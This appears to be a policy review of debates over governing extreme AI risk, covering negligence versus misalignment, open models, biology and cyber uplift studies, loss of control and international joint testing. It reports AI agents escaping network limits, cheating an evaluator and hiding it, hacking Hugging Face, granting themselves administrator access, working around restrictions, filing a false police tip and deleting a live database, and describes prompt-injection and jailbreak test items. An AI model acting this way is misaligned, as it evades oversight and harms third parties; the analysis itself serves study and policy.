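Supporters of joint testing, of an international institution and of national control disagree about who should guard against extreme risks, but most agree that somebody must. Others think international bodies should focus mainly on something else. Some of these critics blame careless companies for problems that other people attribute to misalignment. Some expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to adapt, and some worry that the focus on catastrophe harms open-weight developers and poorer countries.

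### Misalignment or negligence

The first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examined the July breach of Hugging Face as a warning about loss of control. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) replied in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. They took issue with the brief's choice of case, framing and proposed solution, and with the panel's own lack of transparency.

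The critics argue that the panel presumed something peculiar to agents had gone wrong when it chose to take up an incident involving agents first. They see the incident as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. They would have started by asking who built and deployed the system, and what incentives those people had to secure it.

The critics argue that the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. If a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces any rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They also object to describing agents as if they were people. The panel said it used words such as "cheat" and "try" only as shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the good of the group. The critics think an agent's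 reasoning text reflects only what output is plausible given its training data and the context, so nobody should read motives into it.

Third, Tucker and colleagues think the panel favoured a technical fix over civil liability, the law that lets victims claim damages. The panel discussed liability but warned that it would be hard to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one company. Tucker and colleagues argue that liability for corporate misbehaviour already gives governments grounds to act, without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe.

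Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had already made three of the critics' complaints about opacity in July, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They pointed out that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, had published no declarations of its members' interests, and had not explained how it ranked its topics. They said this was no evidence of capture, but readers can't tell whether catastrophic risk is so prominent because it matters most or because some prominent members study it. Dignum is not hostile to the idea of such a panel, and served on the UN advisory body that recommended it.

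*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Such ties wouldn't make the panel's account of the breach wrong, and others can check the facts because the panel drew on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The complaint about priorities is harder to answer because people can't check the panel's choice of topic in the same way.

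The negligence argument fits some accidents well. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one from April 2026, when a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential problem at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the live database. If the company had limited what that key could do, the database would have survived whatever the agent was trying to do. Brinsa, a consultant, adds that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

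UK AISI's tests of Astra partly support the critics. Clearer instructions nearly ended its attacks on outside targets, so most of the misbehaviour depended on conditions people had set. But even at 2 attacks in 500 runs, a company running 100,000 such tasks would expect about 400 attacks.

The UN panel accepts much of this criticism. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it writes that the "immediate lesson" of the breach was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. But it is more worried that training can produce agents that knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. Poor security and an agent's misconduct can both help explain the same accident. Better security might well have stopped the July agents, but a more capable agent might find a way through it, and Astra can already find unknown flaws in well-defended software. A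 program that keeps finding ways around a barrier is dangerous whether or not it has motives.

Lawyers also doubt that liability law is ready. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, argues that existing doctrines of corporate liability are broadly adaptable but work less well when a claim depends on finding one person at fault for what an opaque system did. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps in the law that matter most for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, is more hopeful, but thinks the law has to change before companies will answer for catastrophic risks.

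Even a perfect court can't make a company pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $5 billion. It would refuse to spend $20 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $50 billion of expected harm. Liability therefore works much better for accidents like the one at PocketOS than for extreme risks.

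Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to build on rules already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and China's binding rules on algorithms, rather than treat current rules as unfit for frontier models. They fear that dismissing these rules pushes governments towards discretionary measures. Their example is the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which American officials imposed and then reversed at their own discretion. They also want the panel to publish its methods and disagreements, set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and receive pooled funding that no single government can tie to a particular report.

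### How fast AI spreads

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more broadly that AI is a normal technology, not something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for enormous effects. They use it to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how people should treat it.

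The prediction depends on separating what a model can do from what people do with it. Narayanan's slides on the paper describe four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies then turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Next, early adopters use the product to make simple apps. Last, people and organisations adapt to what it makes possible. Benchmarks measure progress at the first stage and give little information about the others.

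According to a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, adoption trails technical ability by decades in areas where mistakes can kill, because institutions, organisations and regulators all slow it down. A hospital that wants to use a new diagnostic model may have to wait for approval, change its records system and retrain its staff. The delay is frustrating, but it also protects patients. If 3% of hospitals had adopted a flawed model by the time someone noticed the flaw, the other 97% could avoid it.

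Events in 2026 have weakened the description of AI as ordinary software more than the claim that adoption is slow. Models that help to solve long-standing mathematical problems look less like ordinary software than the models of early 2025 did, but hospitals still have to change their records systems to use them. The July breach exposed a different weakness in the argument, because slow adoption gave no protection against a model that OpenAI had not released and Hugging Face had not chosen to use. Attackers don't wait for regulators either, and most of the extreme risks on the official lists come from people or agents that can avoid the limits that slow careful institutions.

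In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But the blogger says it doesn't follow that a technology resembles earlier ones just because its effects arrive gradually at first. In the version posted on the forum LessWrong, the blogger accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, but for nearly the opposite reason. The blogger argues that if AI is unlike anything before it, the West can't risk slowing its defences while adversaries improve their attacks. That view is closer to the case for national control than for joint testing.

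According to oliviahelens's summary, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading policy goal and to rely on resilience against catastrophic risks. Resilience means that society can withstand an attack or accident whatever caused it. For example, a company that checks orders for synthetic DNA can catch a dangerous one whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. An international body that took this advice would collect evidence on how AI fails in use and help countries protect their laboratories, hospitals and power grids. It would spend less time on thresholds for individual models.

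Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic interventions will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. How seriously to take this warning depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Suppose strict controls would do 1 unit of harm if AI is normal and 20 units of good if it isn't, and let *p* be the probability that it isn't. The controls are worth having if 20*p* is more than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above about 5%. If they would do only 2 units of good, *p* would have to be above a third. These numbers are illustrative, and the UN panel found no reliable estimate of how likely the worst outcomes are. The lack of an estimate is a strong reason to follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to reduce uncertainty, and joint testing is one way to do it.

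### Open models and poorer countries

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs, as the legal review site Jotwell points out. Many critics of the focus on catastrophe care most about those harms or about who controls the technology.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that "the biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). His company had suffered the breach that worried everyone else at the meeting. When his staff tried to use closed frontier models against the attack, the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish them from attackers and blocked them. The staff turned instead to Nvidia's version of the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Delangue also warned that fear-based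 stories about AI lead to poor decisions.

Delangue has a commercial interest in open models. His company hosts them, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that run many of them, has bought it, according to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026). But the incident is still evidence that safeguards against misuse can fail the people they should protect. It is less direct evidence against safety tests, because his complaint was not about them.

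A developer of a closed model can meet a safety standard with filters, monitoring and user bans. An open-weight developer loses all of these once people download the model, and users can train away its refusals. Requiring such safeguards for every model above a threshold would in effect ban open-weight models above it. Only companies that keep their models closed would then have the most capable ones, which is a stronger form of the regulatory capture that Sacks complained about. China also has a stake, since its companies make some of the best open-weight models. At the same meeting, its ambassador called for more open-source cooperation and warned against "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

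People who take extreme risks seriously answer that attackers benefit from the same freedom. Somebody attacking a hospital could run GLM-5.2 unfiltered and unmonitored. UK AISI found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, the hospital has about that long to fix the flaws a new closed model can find before anyone can download a similar tool. Companies could also give defenders special access, as Anthropic does by exempting some trusted users from its filters. This would help Hugging Face more than a small clinic in Kenya, because the AI companies would still decide whom to trust.

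Poorer countries have a wider complaint. After the UN's Global Dialogue in July, the digital rights group Derechos Digitales (2026) argued that AI's benefits go to a few, while its harms fall on workers and communities along a supply chain that runs from mining to data processing. Research ICT Africa's *Determining responsibility for agentic AI* argues that rules that sort frontier technology into tiers of risk fail to consider AI in its current forms and leave users to bear the social harms. Some of these harms are already severe. Sonia Livingstone told the Dialogue that in 11 countries of the Global South, up to one child per classroom reported that someone had used AI to make sexually explicit deepfakes of them (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?*).

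Joint testing would do little for these children, and a shared repository of test results wouldn't give their governments any control over the models. The UN panel identified the concentration of computing power, data and talent as a problem but recommended no reforms to redistribute control over them, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. Such critics would have the UN start with these reforms and with harms that people can already document.

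But Livingstone sits on the UN panel, and her figures come from its preliminary report, so the panel has not ignored present harms. Several poorer countries also want action on extreme risks, and Kenya and Sierra Leone have signed appeals for it. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, told the Security Council that it could not wait for a total collapse before building collective defences, though he also warned against over-regulation. A country with few hospitals has more to fear from a pandemic than a rich one. Deciding how a small UN staff should divide its time is harder, and member governments have so far given no public answer.

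### Reports and audits that both sides want

Delangue wants the law to require developers to disclose incidents and share full agent traces. He said that Hugging Face was the first company to disclose an attack by autonomous agents, but that similar incidents had happened inside frontier companies months earlier. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents were involved in one of them, at RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. The UN panel adds to the case for sharing by noting that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

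A researcher studying misalignment needs the agents' traces, while a court deciding on negligence needs to know who approved the test, what security checks that person made and when they learned of the breach. Governments could require both in the same report at little extra cost, and victims in other countries would then have evidence for a claim.

Outside audits raise the same issue. Auditors can miss an unsecured network if they test only the model, or a model that will look for another way out if they check only the network. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, wants assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it". An audit of both would examine the company conduct that Tucker and colleagues think the panel neglected.

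## How strong the evidence of catastrophic risk is

The four views differ partly because people read the same evidence differently. No known AI-assisted attack and no escaped AI agent has caused catastrophic harm, so researchers study earlier steps towards a disaster, such as whether a model helps novices do better laboratory work. The evidence that AI models have dangerous abilities is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. There is one well-documented incident of loss of control, which people stopped.

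### Biological misuse

A model can answer biology questions well without helping a beginner do the work. To measure how much a model helps, known as uplift, researchers compare novices who have a model with similar novices who have only the internet. Two such studies came out in February 2026. One used written and computer-based problems, the other used a real laboratory, and their results look very different.

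*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of hard problems relevant to biosecurity. (LLM stands for large language model, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and worked through written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long task, either with AI or without it. Everyone had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

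Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may be unfair to them. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, which suggests the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards.

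These effects are large, but they come from small groups of people who knew whether they had AI. A few participants also found some of the questions online. The bigger limitation is that nobody had to do laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading American models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The models' safety filters were switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't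 know which group each one came from.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted for those tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no measurable difference to the main result, in the first row, but it seems to have helped with parts of the work. The difference in the last row is larger than chance would usually produce, and people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. More of them also completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible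 range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The top of that range is just below the bottom of the written study's range. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but much of the advantage seen in the written study seems to disappear in the laboratory. One likely reason is that novices can't tell when a model is wrong. In the task that most needed accurate analysis, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique should look like.

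AI may still help novices. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models tested are also more than a year old. GPT-6 Astra, released a year after the trial, did better than most of the experts on OpenAI's test of laboratory procedures. Hong and colleagues note that trained researchers can spot a model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions. AI might therefore help a trained person more than a beginner, but neither study measured this.

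Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents, and nobody had to combine the steps into one process.

Even a precise figure for uplift would not be enough to estimate how likely a successful attack is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten groups attempt an attack over a decade, each with a 1% chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If AI made each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to about 13%, and if it made each group 4.16 times as likely, to about 35%. Nobody knows the real number of groups or their chance of success, which depend on who wants to attempt an attack, whether they can get materials, and whether health authorities contain the result. AI could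 also increase the number of groups that try.

The laboratory evidence is therefore consistent with a modest increase in a risk of unknown size. It justifies precautions because the possible harm is so large, but it doesn't show that a biological catastrophe is likely.

### Cyberattack

Cyber tests come closer to real conditions because a simulated network can run the same kind of software as a real one. UK AISI has published some of the most detailed results.

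One of the AI Security Institute's methods is to estimate how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, and then find the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, these were tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (AI Security Institute, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). That is nearly a sixfold increase per year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every 8 months, or a little under threefold per year.

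Two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did so well that the method stopped working properly. They almost never failed the longest tasks, and only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. The estimates are also very uncertain, since the institute timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks. But METR got a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for software tasks in general.

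UK AISI also builds "cyber ranges", whole simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. A later version of Mythos Preview solved one range, which requires a 32-step attack on a small company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range in 3 of 10. These networks had no active defenders, and the model already had access to them when it started.

The institute therefore spent five months building a much harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a made-up company doing sensitive research, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders left no deliberate route in, so a model has to find its own. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two of three OpenAI models solved the range every time they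 completed a run. The times and costs are from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The results show that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds in this setting, for less than the price of a cheap laptop, but a dozen runs is too small a sample to prove that it always does. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). UK AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

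The range was easier than a real company's network in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes. UK AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it and responding. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended, so the result is better evidence that the models can move through a network than that they can get in from outside. The network was smaller than most and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. UK AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because they show what the models did in one environment rather than the most they could do.

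On 24 November the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. As late as 22 September, software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use agent software that security professionals wrote to test their own defences. They run it on cheap open-weight models or on model access from illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

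This comes from an agency that investigates incidents, and it is strong evidence that AI helps attackers but much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is near. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited, and thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The tools' advantages are speed, low cost and persistence. For now, they are easy to detect because they make so much noise on a network. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

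Attacks could become more frequent without becoming more severe. A thousand small breaches would be expensive, but they would be an extreme risk only if they hit something many people depend on, at the same time, and kept it from working for long. The models in Zero Energy broke into a network, but they did not have to stay hidden from a security team, move from office computers to the machines that run a power station, and keep the power off while engineers tried to restore it.

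That gap may narrow quickly. In July UK AISI could not say whether open-weight models would match the large improvement that closed models had made in spring. By December one had matched the closed frontier of June. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model, whose weights became public in November, did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new ranges, though neither completed the institute's hardest range. If open-weight models keep trailing by four to seven months, people will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI's safeguards, between January and April 2027. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

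Defenders will have better tools too, and some have already used AI to find many flaws. But Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to gain more at first. An attacker can run an agent on someone else's network and accept that it will sometimes break things, but a hospital can't take that risk with its own network.

### Loss of control

The best evidence about loss of control is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which became famous for a breach in July 2026 but began in May. Over that period, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps, according to the September brief from the UN's Independent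 International Scientific Panel on AI.

Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally, which carried out most of the attack. In Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to attempts to complete hacking tests, including one called ExploitGym. The company's investigation also found that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. In a separate test, another internal model gave itself administrator access.

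The facts are unusually well established for an accident inside a company. According to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), two outside research firms published technical reports on the same day as OpenAI, although OpenAI has still not disclosed some details.

Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that in this incident all three came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents pursued a high score even when that meant breaking rules. They were skilled enough to break into other people's systems, and OpenAI's security didn't stop them.

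An incident like this requires all three conditions, which helps explain why Tucker and colleagues could blame a careless company while the panel worried more about misalignment. The panel doubts that today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, concludes only that stopping these agents doesn't guarantee that people could stop more capable ones. It doesn't predict that a severe loss of control will happen, and it gives no probability or date for one. The panel also doesn't treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable.

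OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for a time, but people eventually stopped them. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to keep going after people tried to shut it down, get enough computing power and access to do serious harm, and avoid mistakes that exposed it. Its goal would also have to be one that people could not easily satisfy or block. Agents that pursue a better test score are dangerous when they are good at hacking, but they have no obvious reason to hold on to power after the test is over.

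However, the incident was one of several. Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. When UK AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises with clear rules, all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The problem has persisted in newer models, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) showed. For those simulations, the institute had turned off the filters that should block such attacks to see what the model would attempt.

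All these tests are weaker as evidence because the testers asked the models to hack something. An agent that is told to break into one network and also breaks into another has done something seriously wrong, but it has exceeded its assignment rather than started a project of its own. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

Anthropic's report of 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covers ordinary work inside the company as well as tests. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. Anthropic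 called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models and was about nine months old at the time. An agent evidently doesn't need frontier capability to do something nobody asked for, although it would need far more to cause a disaster that way. The police were more concerned about the delay, and called the two months that Anthropic took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". With a more capable agent, two months could be long enough for the damage to become permanent.

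Counts of incidents are hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks went well. UK AISI reported both numbers for its July exercise, but that exercise used hacking tasks with live internet access, which are close to the worst case. The rate in everyday use must be far lower, or companies that run agents all day would have noticed. How much lower it is remains one of the most important unknowns about this risk.

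The evidence establishes the first steps of the loss-of-control argument. A sceptic can no longer reasonably say, as they could before 2026, that misaligned agents exist only in thought experiments and contrived tests. The later steps, from an agent that breaks rules to one that people can't stop, still rest on argument.

### What experts estimate

Because direct evidence is lacking, some researchers have asked experts to estimate the probability of catastrophe. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause this outcome, and the median answer was 10%. Depending on the wording,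 between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

The second version describes one way the outcome in the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median answer doubled, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and were reacting to the wording. About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to respond than others.

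A different approach is to ask skilled forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had experts debate the risks for months with "superforecasters", people who have predicted world events unusually accurately. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The median estimates for AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 were 12% among the experts and about 2% among the superforecasters. The debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

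The spread makes these figures hard to use. At 3%, extinction from AI would deserve as much money and attention as almost anything governments do. At 0.38% it might still deserve a lot, but the case for slowing a useful technology would be weaker. Nobody can settle the matter by checking who was right about earlier cases, because there haven't been any, whereas a weather forecaster with hundreds of predictions can check whether it rained on 30% of the days given a 30% chance.

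Forecasters have a record on nearer-term questions about AI, and they have erred in both directions. Those who predicted the results of the novice biology trial expected 27% of the people with AI to finish the core tasks, but 5.2% did. They also expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no measurable difference. In the 2022 tournament, however, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how fast models would improve and overestimated how quickly the improvement would help beginners in a laboratory. A forecast of catastrophe depends on both kinds of judgement, so it isn't clear whether such forecasts are too high or too low.

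Both surveys also predate the models and incidents of 2026, and they cover outcomes far worse than most of the extreme risks on the official lists. A cyberattack that killed 20,000 people would count as an extreme risk, but neither survey covers an event of that size. The figures are good evidence that many informed people take the worst outcomes seriously, but poor evidence of how likely those outcomes are.

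### What would raise or lower concern

For biology, the most useful new evidence would be a larger version of the laboratory trial with current models. By a standard approximation, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, instead of about 75, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from the internet group's 6.6% success rate. If people with 2026 models completed the core tasks several times as often as people without them, there would be much more reason to worry, and more still if trained biologists gained as much as novices. If a well-run trial of that size again found little effect, that would be reassuring about beginners, at least until the next generation of models. A foiled plot in which a model had solved the plotters' technical problems would also be alarming, even if nobody could measure the uplift.

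UK AISI is already planning some of the cyber tests that would help. The next version of Zero Energy will have two separate starting points, one outside the network and one inside, and the institute has said it intends to add active defenders to its ranges. The results so far would look less threatening if models as capable as Astra mostly failed against a competent security team, and more threatening if they got in from outside and stayed hidden for weeks. For real-world attacks, severity matters more than number. An AI-run attack that shut down hospitals or electricity in several places for days would be a step towards catastrophe, while another thousand thefts of customer data would not. A fall in successful attacks while AI tools kept spreading would suggest that defenders were catching up.

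An agent that kept operating after its developer had tried to stop it would be the clearest warning of loss of control. Another bad sign would be agents breaking rules and hiding it more often as they became more capable, during ordinary office work that involves no hacking. Concern should fall if such behaviour becomes less frequent in everyday use over several generations of models, or if companies that have fixed their security stop having incidents even as their agents get better at finding flaws.

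A drop in *reported* incidents would be harder to interpret. It could mean that agents had become safer, that companies were reporting less, or that agents had become better at hiding what they did. Outside investigators could tell these explanations apart only if they had access to logs that the agents had not tampered with.

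## Whether tests can find the dangers, and what joint testing adds

Supporters of joint testing expect several countries to catch dangers that one would miss. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has published three joint exercises, the last in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later one as of November 2026. The exercises therefore predate the models and incidents that now worry governments most. The institutes also ran them mainly to learn how to test together, rather than to check whether models were safe.

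### The three exercises

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead countries | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (hacking) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models, two for each strand |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, a multilingual test | Requests involving crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks; hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
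| Languages | 14, in the multilingual test only | 10 | 9, in the fraud and leak tests |
| Scoring | Correct answers | People judged whether answers were acceptable, and a model graded them too | People passed or failed each task, and two models graded them too; hacking tasks counted as solved or unsolved |

The pilot aimed to compare procedures, so it used public tests that good models had probably already mastered. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the American team scored the model at 96.4% on school maths, the British team at 94.8% and the Singaporean team initially at 89.9%. On reading comprehension, their scores for the model ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100. Only the American team ran the multilingual test, in which the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

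For the language exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin. Native speakers at the institutes then judged the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

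The UK also led a hacking strand, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Testers ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking challenges and on 13,000 prompts from a French test, with ten attempts at each. The Network warned against using the results to decide whether a model was safe to release.

The agent exercise gave models simulated tools and tasks to complete. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. In others, the agent had to notice a risk without being told, such as a password in a batch of tweets the user wanted to post. Each agent faced 156 tasks per language. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026)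 reports that a large closed model passed about 46% of them on average and a smaller open-weight model about 23%. In the hacking strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two other open models on 119 challenges, mainly to learn which settings affect the score.

### Why the agents scored so much lower

The gap between these pass rates and the earlier 85.1% and 73.7% looks alarming. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* finds a similar gap when it compares the best results. The highest scores for any combination of model and risk were about 99% in conversation and 60% to 70% for agents.

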